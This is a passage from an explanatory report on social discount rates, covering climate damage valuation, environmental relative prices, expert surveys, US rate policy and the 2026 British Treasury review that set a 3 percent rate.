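Climate change is large, but one power station's contribution to it is small. Economists can therefore value the damage from an extra ton of carbon dioxide as a small change, provided that they start from a future that already includes the expected warming. They need to compare welfare directly when a policy, such as a global treaty, changes the whole path. This distinction answers the objection about size, but it doesn't help with lost species or deaths.

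In place of one discounted total, Tarsney proposes listing five kinds of cost separately:

- lost consumption of ordinary goods
- lost environmental goods that are hard to replace
- harms such as disease and displacement, which fall mostly on the worst off
- deaths
- the risk of a global catastrophe

He would also separate a policy's costs to the rich from its costs to the poor, and have people decide openly how much the present generation must sacrifice.

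The last item on the list shows that calculating welfare directly has its own problems. Tarsney cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity might experience as many as 10^54 years of life. If δ is zero and a government simply adds up well-being, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion trillion would outweigh almost anything else it could do. Listing that risk separately keeps it from outweighing the other costs. But ministers who receive five lists and no total can reach opposite decisions from the same analysis. They still have to weigh the lists against one another, which Tarsney regards as an ethical judgement that a discount rate only hides.

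### When nature becomes scarcer

Someone who applies one discount rate to everything also assumes that the prices of different goods will stay the same relative to one another. If incomes grow and the amount of unspoiled nature doesn't, people will give up more and more of other goods for a little extra nature. In a standard model with two goods,

growth in the relative price of nature = (growth of consumption − growth of nature) / s

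where s measures how easily other goods can replace nature. The table applies this to a wetland whose services in 2126 would be worth £1,000 at today's prices. Consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent.

| Ease of replacing nature (s) | Change in the amount of nature | Growth in its price | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price assumed constant | Not considered | 0% | £52 |
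| 2 | None | 0.75% | £110 |
| 1 | None | 1.5% | £231 |
| 1 | Shrinks 0.5% a year | 2% | £377 |
| 0.5 | None | 3% | £1,000 |
| 0.5 | Shrinks 0.5% a year | 4% | £2,628 |

Freeman and Groom want the price of ecosystem services to rise with incomes by default, as in the third row. As with health, an analyst could get the same result by keeping the price constant and discounting at about 1.5 percent, but Freeman and Groom prefer to change the price. A bypass may save travel time and destroy a wetland, and no single rate would suit both effects. In its 2021 *Environmental discount rate review conclusion*, HM Treasury had already chosen to adjust prices rather than use a special environmental rate. Of the 11 academic experts who answered Freeman and Groom's survey, eight opposed a special rate and three were unsure.

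For nature as for health, the experts worried most that officials would adopt the single rate without the changing prices. Few such price schedules exist, and some survey respondents said the data to build them are often missing. Freeman and Groom call the schedules a necessary condition for using one set of discount rates. On the default assumption, an official who discounts a wetland at 3 percent and holds its price constant undervalues it more than fourfold over a century.

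Prices don't work well for things that have no substitute or can't be restored. For things with no substitute, Freeman and Groom suggest setting a target and deriving the price from the cost of meeting it, as the Treasury does for carbon. For things that can't be restored, they recommend real options analysis, which values the chance to decide later. Suppose a dam would permanently flood a valley. It costs £100 million and will prove to be worth either £200 million or £40 million, with equal probability, and engineers will know which in ten years. Building now brings an expected gain of £20 million. Waiting, and building only if the dam is worth £200 million, brings an expected gain worth £37 million today at a 3 percent discount rate, and preserves the valley if the dam is worth only £40 million.

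### Where the British review wants explicit welfare analysis

According to Freeman and Groom, any present value depends on three assumptions. A project twice the size must be worth twice as much, two projects together must be worth the sum of their separate values, and officials must be able to list the possible futures and give each a probability. If any of these assumptions fails, there may be no correct discount rate.

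Large projects meant to transform a region often break the first two. The Treasury commissioned the review partly because critics thought its manual was bad at assessing such projects. Suppose a railway costs £1 billion and would bring benefits of £900 million on its own, while new housing costs £500 million and would bring £450 million. Built together, they would bring £1.8 billion. If the transport and housing departments appraise them separately, they will reject both, although the pair is worth £300 million more than it costs. Lowering the discount rate might get them approved, but it would also let through bad projects that don't raise each other's benefits.

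Freeman and Groom therefore want the Treasury to use explicit welfare analysis for major transformational projects and for any costs and benefits more than about 125 years away. Their main example of such distant effects is decommissioning nuclear power stations. If the Treasury would rather keep discounting in these cases, they advise using the same principles and rates as for other projects.

The 125-year limit exists because errors in the rate compound. An error of half a percentage point changes the value of a benefit by about 87 percent after 125 years and 350 percent after 300. Explicit welfare analysis does not remove this problem. If a nuclear waste store would save each person in 2326 a few pounds, the change is small for everybody, so a direct calculation with the same δ, η and growth forecast gives almost the same answer as discounting. Changing δ from 0.5 percent to zero multiplies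 the result by about 4.5 with either method.

Lucas concludes that for policies with very long effects, present value is "an intrinsically unreliable measure of value" whatever the rate, and that governments need other criteria. Freeman and Groom more modestly propose publishing the undiscounted costs and benefits over time so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately. For nuclear waste, these figures are probably more useful than a welfare total, because they show who pays and who is protected without depending on δ.

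### Effort and transparency

Freeman and Groom also want the effort spent on an appraisal to match the size and complexity of the project. Anyone can check whether a department discounted at 3 percent. To check a direct welfare calculation, an auditor has to examine forecasts of how much different groups will consume over a century or more, with and without the project, and the department that wants the project will often have made those forecasts. The department might claim, for example, that a railway will raise the country's growth rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody could confirm or refute this from the data, but it would make the country 1 percent richer after a century. If the country consumes £2 trillion a year, that is £20 billion a year even without any other growth, enough to justify almost any railway.

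Explicit welfare analysis also needs probabilities, so, like discounting, it fails if officials cannot assign them. Freeman and Groom mention the alternative of choosing the policy that would leave the least regret in the worst case, but describe such methods as largely untested in practice. They also warn that people often call probabilities unknowable when they are only hard to estimate.

The Treasury could limit abuse by fixing δ, η and the growth forecast centrally and requiring departments to publish the ordinary present value beside the welfare result. The two should nearly match for a small project. Where they differ, the department should have to identify the large change in somebody's consumption that explains the gap, and defend its forecast of that change.

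## What experts recommend and what governments do

A treasury that sets δ, η and the growth forecast centrally still needs someone to choose the values. Governments usually ask economists, and several surveys since 2018 have recorded which values specialists would choose and why.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 economists who had published on discounting for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). They asked what rate a government should apply to safe benefits more than a century away, and what values of δ, η and growth each economist would use. They also asked each economist to divide 100 percent between normative reasons for choosing a rate, such as justice towards later generations, and positive ones, such as forecasts of interest rates. On average, the economists gave normative reasons a weight of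 61.5 percent.

| Question | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1.35 | 1 |
| Growth of consumption per person | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Safe interest rate | 2.4% | 2% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.3% | 2% |

The mean answers for δ, η and growth give a Ramsey rate of 3.4 percent, more than a percentage point above the mean rate that the same respondents recommended. Most of them did not just apply the formula to their own parameters. Some presumably allowed for uncertain growth, and many gave weight to interest rates. So an official who puts the experts' δ and η into the plain formula may get a rate that the experts would reject.

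Individual recommendations ran from zero to 10 percent, but more than three-quarters of respondents would accept 2 percent, and 92 percent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 percent. Stern's 1.4 percent is within the 1 to 3 percent range and Nordhaus's 5.5 percent is well above it, although Nordhaus was matching the return on ordinary investments, while the survey asked about safe benefits.

In 2023 Nesje and the same three colleagues reported philosophers' answers to similar questions. The philosophers put 78.5 percent of the weight on normative reasons, 17 points more than the economists, but the philosophers' median discount rate was also 2 percent. The paper's title, *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons*, is a fair summary. The agreement is useful to a government that wants a rate few experts will attack. The agreement is weaker evidence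 that 2 percent is correct, since two groups can reach the same figure through errors that happen to offset each other.

Freeman and Groom ran the third survey for the British Treasury in 2026. Its 109 respondents were a wide range of people with an interest in the Treasury's manual. Asked which approach the government should use, 68 percent chose the welfare approach, 10 percent chose the market approach and 22 percent were unsure. Among the experts the reviewers had invited, 43 percent were unsure. Respondents who work with a manual based on social welfare may favour what they know, which is a reason for some caution about the 68 percent. Familiarity is a less likely explanation for the experts' doubts. These may reflect the same attitude as that of the economists in the 2018 survey, who gave well over a third of the weight to interest rates when allowed to split their answer.

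### Combining views that conflict

Millner and Heal expect no consensus on δ, so they turn to social choice theory for ways to combine the differing views instead of declaring one of them right. Their approach is more systematic than taking the median answer from a survey, which a government could also do.

The simplest way to combine these views is to apply Weitzman's averaging method to the weight each gives to later well-being. Suppose half of a committee holds that δ is zero and the other half holds that it is 3 percent. A unit of well-being a century from now has a weight of 1 for the first half and 0.05 for the second, so the committee's average is 0.53. Nearly all of that comes from the members who hold that δ is zero. If they made up only 5 percent of the committee, the average would be about 0.10, and they would still account for half of it.

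Averaging can lead a committee to make a plan that a later committee with the same views cancels. Suppose a committee split evenly between the two views can provide 100 units of well-being in 2126 or 120 units in 2146. In 2026, it values the first at about 53 units and the second at 62, so it plans for 2146. In 2126, a new committee with the same split averages again. The 100 units are now immediate and count in full, while the 120 units count for 93, so the new committee cancels the plan.

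Millner and Heal have argued in earlier work that a committee can keep its plans in force if it does not restart the averaging each year. The committee of 2126 would keep using the weights set in 2026, under which the patient view would by then dominate. The drawback is that this treats 2026 as a special date. The committee could instead vote on δ. If each member prefers values closer to her own, the median wins, which for the economists in the 2018 survey would be 0.5 percent. The result does not depend on how far the other members' values are from the median, so it would still have been 0.5 percent if every economist above the median had said 10 percent.

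These procedures still require an ethical judgement, because somebody must choose who sits on the committee. But they can produce a decision that people who disagree can each recognise as having counted their view. Millner and Heal find that the most promising procedures all lead to low rates for the distant future, which supports a declining schedule more strongly than any one person's δ does.

### The American rates

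The United States has taken its rates from markets for longer than almost any other country. From 1972 the White House budget office told agencies to discount at 10 percent, and in 1992 it lowered the rate to 7 percent, an estimate of what private capital earned before tax. Its 2003 guidance on regulations, Circular A-4, kept the 7 percent rate and added a 3 percent rate for displaced consumption, which was roughly what ten-year government bonds had paid after inflation over the previous thirty years.

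The budget office repeated the bond calculation in 2023, after two decades of falling interest rates. It proposed 1.7 percent in a draft and adopted 2 percent in the final text, with slightly lower rates for the distant future. It also dropped the 7 percent rate and told agencies that expected a rule to displace investment to use the consumption-equivalent method that Kelleher recommends.

| Rate | Source of the rate | Value today of $1 million in 30 years |
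|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Pre-tax return on private capital | $131,000 |
| 3 percent | Bond yields in the decades before 2003 | $412,000 |
| 2 percent | Bond yields in the decades before 2023 | $552,000 |

The difference was even larger for climate rules. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 caused $190 of damage at a near-term discount rate of 2 percent, $120 at 2.5 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent.

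The agency combined a Ramsey formula with a market rate. The formula gave a lower discount rate to damage in simulated futures with slow growth, and the agency chose δ and η so that the near-term rate matched the 2 percent that bonds had paid. Its main estimate used a δ of 0.2 percent and an η of 1.24, very close to the η that Freeman and Groom later chose for Britain based on taxes, surveys and expert opinion.

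In January 2025 an executive order on deregulation required the budget office to revoke the 2023 text and reinstate the 2003 one, which returned the official discount rates for regulations to 3 and 7 percent. The order included no new estimate of returns on bonds or capital. Ten-year inflation-linked government bonds yielded a little over 2 percent at the time.

Lucas argues that market rates make officials accountable because anyone can check them. In this episode, checking gave a rate of 2 percent, but the government chose 3 percent, since nothing obliges it to update a market rate when the market moves. Supporters of market rates can fairly answer that the government failed to follow their method. The British Treasury's method can be defended in the same way, since the Treasury let its growth figure go out of date.

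### How the British review reached 3 percent

Britain used a market-based discount rate of 6 percent until 2003, then switched to a welfare-based rate of 3.5 percent. The new rate combined a Ramsey rate of 2.5 percent with 1 percent for catastrophic risk, which the Treasury labelled L. In December 2025 James Murray, then the minister in charge of public spending, appointed Freeman and Groom to re-examine the 3.5 percent rate.

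CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, a submission from a research centre at the London School of Economics, recommended keeping the welfare approach. The reviewers did so. They ask first what a safe benefit should be discounted at, and their version of the Ramsey formula has a third term:

0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875 percent

The last 0.5 is an allowance for rare disasters, such as a very deep recession. Even a small chance of one lowers the rate for safe benefits.

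Most of the change from the old 2.5 percent comes from the disaster term, without which the new formula would have given 2.375 percent. The term is among the least certain, with a plausible range of −1 to 0. The formula would give zero if every parameter took the end of its range that lowers the rate, and about 3.1 percent if every parameter took the other end.

Freeman and Groom therefore compare 1.875 percent with outside evidence rather than treat it as the answer. In June 2026 inflation-linked British government bonds yielded 1.7 percent over ten years, 2.2 percent over twenty and thirty, and 2.0 percent over forty. They consider 2 percent a fair summary of these yields. They don't correct for the price index the bonds follow, because they think yields change too much from day to day for that precision to be meaningful. Their survey and other governments' guidelines also point to about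 2 percent, so they settle on 2 percent.

Freeman and Groom then add 1 percent for risk, the same number as the old L but with a new justification. The old allowance combined the chances of extinction, individual death and project obsolescence, with no breakdown of how much each contributed. They move disasters into the safe rate, drop individual deaths, and want officials to account for obsolescence when they forecast a project's benefits. Their 1 percent is a risk premium of the kind investors demand, because most public projects do better when the economy does better. A commuter railway, for example, carries fewer passengers in a slump.

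In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave economists a reason to leave this premium out. They argued that a government spreads a project's risk over so many taxpayers that each bears almost none of it. This works for a risk such as unexpected rock in the path of a tunnel, but not for a slump, when the railway's benefits fall along with everyone's income and there is nobody left to spread the loss to. Freeman and Groom think current evidence makes the Arrow-Lind theorem hard to support.

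The size of the premium is a matter of judgement. A welfare model with rare disasters justifies about 0.5 percent. Markets suggest 1.9 percent, which the reviewers get from a return on British shares about 5 points above safe bonds, an average project only 40 to 50 percent as exposed to the economy as shares are, and a discount because a government faces fewer taxes and other frictions than an investor. Survey answers clustered nearer to 1 percent, and comparable foreign guidelines ranged from 0 to 2. The reviewers chose 1:

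2 + 1 = 3 percent

The reviewers considered giving each project its own risk premium, which many of the academics they consulted strongly favoured. They rejected this as a general rule because Britain has little good evidence on how the benefits of public projects vary with the economy, and because departments in countries that publish such premiums often ignore them, even where using them would help their own projects. A department may still apply for a special premium if it can provide evidence for one.

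### Later years and social insurance

The rate falls for later years because the long-run pattern of growth is uncertain. Many of the survey's respondents expected growth in consumption per person to slip from 1.5 to 1 percent over the next century. The reviewers estimated the schedule from British consumption since 1830. It is slightly flatter than the old one, which was based on American interest rates. Each rate applies only to the years in its own band, so a benefit in year 100 is discounted at 3 percent for the first 30 years, 2.5 percent for the next 45 and 2.25 percent for the last 25.

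| Years from now | Old rate | Review's standard rate | Review's social insurance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

For effects more than 125 years away, the reviewers recommend explicit welfare analysis instead of a discount rate. The next table shows the present value of a £1 million benefit under each schedule.

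| When the benefit arrives | Old rate | Review's standard rate | Review's social insurance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | £356,000 | £412,000 | £640,000 |
| 60 years | £147,000 | £196,000 | £475,000 |
| 100 years | £51,000 | £78,000 | £339,000 |

The social insurance rate is for projects that do the most good when society is in serious trouble. Freeman and Groom give pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks as examples. These projects get a risk premium of −0.5 percent, which lowers the near-term rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a comment by a working group of British actuaries, described social insurance as one of the significant parts of the review.

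A department gains a great deal by getting its project into this class, because a benefit a century away is worth more than four times as much under the insurance schedule as under the standard one. The reviewers are therefore right to require the Treasury's explicit consent. Emissions cuts will be the hard case. The review cites climate economics as a field that has long used the insurance argument, but the evidence is divided on whether cuts bring the largest benefits in rich futures or poor ones, and a department would have to defend one side to get the lower rate.

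A constant risk premium of 1 percent also removes about 63 percent of the value of a benefit that arrives in a century. Such a premium suits a project whose exposure to the economy accumulates over time, such as a toll road that depends on a hundred years of growth. It is less suitable for a benefit whose only risk is that a recession might happen in the year it arrives.

### What the Treasury decided

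The Treasury announced the cut to 3 percent on 4 September 2026, before publishing its reply to the review. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported that ministers presented the cut as part of a plan to increase investment and give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing".

With a fixed budget, the lower rate mostly changes the order in which projects get built. Suppose a department has £100 million, enough to either widen a road that would bring £8 million of benefits a year for 20 years or dig a tunnel that would bring £4.3 million a year for 60 years. On the old schedule, the road's benefits are worth £114 million and the tunnel's £109 million. On the review's schedule, they are worth £119 million and £121 million, so the department should now dig the tunnel. The road's benefits would still exceed its cost, but the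 department would have no money left to build it.

The government formally responded to the review with the Budget on 28 October. According to the University of York, the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the 3 percent rate, and the government promised a review every five years. Freeman and Groom had asked for reviews at least that often, and sooner if growth forecasts change materially.

According to the university, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. That leaves three they did not accept, which the university does not identify. The effect depends heavily on which three they were. If the Treasury rejected the social insurance rate, a £1 million benefit from a pandemic defence in thirty years would be valued at £412,000 today instead of £640,000. If it kept its separate health rate, hospitals and railways would go on using different discount tables.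 If it kept the test with δ at zero, very little would change.

### Market data as a check on a welfare rate

The British method starts from a welfare formula and then adjusts the answer to resemble a bond yield, so a sceptic could call it in effect a compromise. Freeman and Groom deny this, because they use bond yields only as evidence about the welfare rate.

There is a good case for using market yields to set the safe rate. Investors who expect faster growth want to borrow against it, which pushes yields up, so yields reflect expected growth. If δ, η and the disaster allowance are right, a yield of 2 percent implies that consumption per person will grow by 1.6 percent a year instead of the 1.5 percent in the formula. Raising the rate from 1.875 to 2 percent is then equivalent to a small increase in the growth forecast, which no supporter of the welfare approach should object to. The reviewers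 likewise recommend treating a large gap between yields and the formula as a reason to check whether the growth forecast is out of date.

The argument doesn't extend to every parameter. If ministers set δ to zero on ethical grounds, the welfare estimate would drop to 1.375 percent, but bond yields would stay the same because investors would be as impatient as before. If the Treasury then averaged the two rates, it would partly reverse the ministers' decision. That would be a mistake if δ represents what people today owe future generations, but not if it only describes how much today's citizens care about them.

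The market estimates made the most difference to the risk premium. The welfare estimates alone would have given a rate of 1.875 + 0.5, or about 2.4 percent, and the market estimates alone 2 + 1.9, or 3.9 percent. The recommended 3 percent is about two-fifths of the way from the welfare rate to the market rate. £1 million received in thirty years is worth £495,000 today at the welfare rate, £412,000 at the recommended rate and £317,000 at the market rate.

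Economists have never fully explained why shares pay so much more than safe assets. If the reason is that people dread bad times more than the standard welfare function assumes, then the function is wrong and the market premium helps to correct it. If the reason is taxes, borrowing limits and the habits of fund managers, the premium has little to do with welfare. The reviewers adjust for some of these frictions but cannot separate the two explanations, so their figure of 1 percent seems to be a compromise between them.

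The four sources that agree on 2 percent are also less independent than they look. Experts who fill in surveys already know what bonds yield, foreign guidelines draw on both bonds and surveys, and Freeman and Groom helped to run all three of the surveys described here. When sources share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than the reviewers' formula for combining independent estimates implies.

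The dispute over market rates still affects privately financed projects. Suppose a firm builds a hospital for £100 million and the government repays it over thirty years at a return of 6 percent, which takes £7.26 million a year. Those payments have a present value of £134 million at 3.5 percent and £142 million at 3 percent, so the Treasury's change from the first rate to the second makes private finance look more expensive even though the contract is the same. Freeman and Groom answer that officials should match each discount rate to the risk each side bears. Once the hospital is built, the firm's income is nearly safe, while the government keeps whatever value remains after paying the firm and so bears more risk, like a household with a large mortgage. In principle, officials should then discount the hospital's public benefits at a higher rate than the payments. Freeman and Groom leave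 the Treasury to determine whether departments can do this in practice.

The review also benefited from its timing. For about a decade up to 2022, yields on inflation-linked British bonds were below zero, while the official safe rate was 2.5 percent. If the reviewers had reported in 2021, the market check would have contradicted the formula, and they would have had to decide how much of the gap to attribute to the Bank of England's bond purchases and how much to treat as evidence about growth. They attribute the old gap to such temporary factors, and recommend an early review if real yields are again negative for a sustained period.
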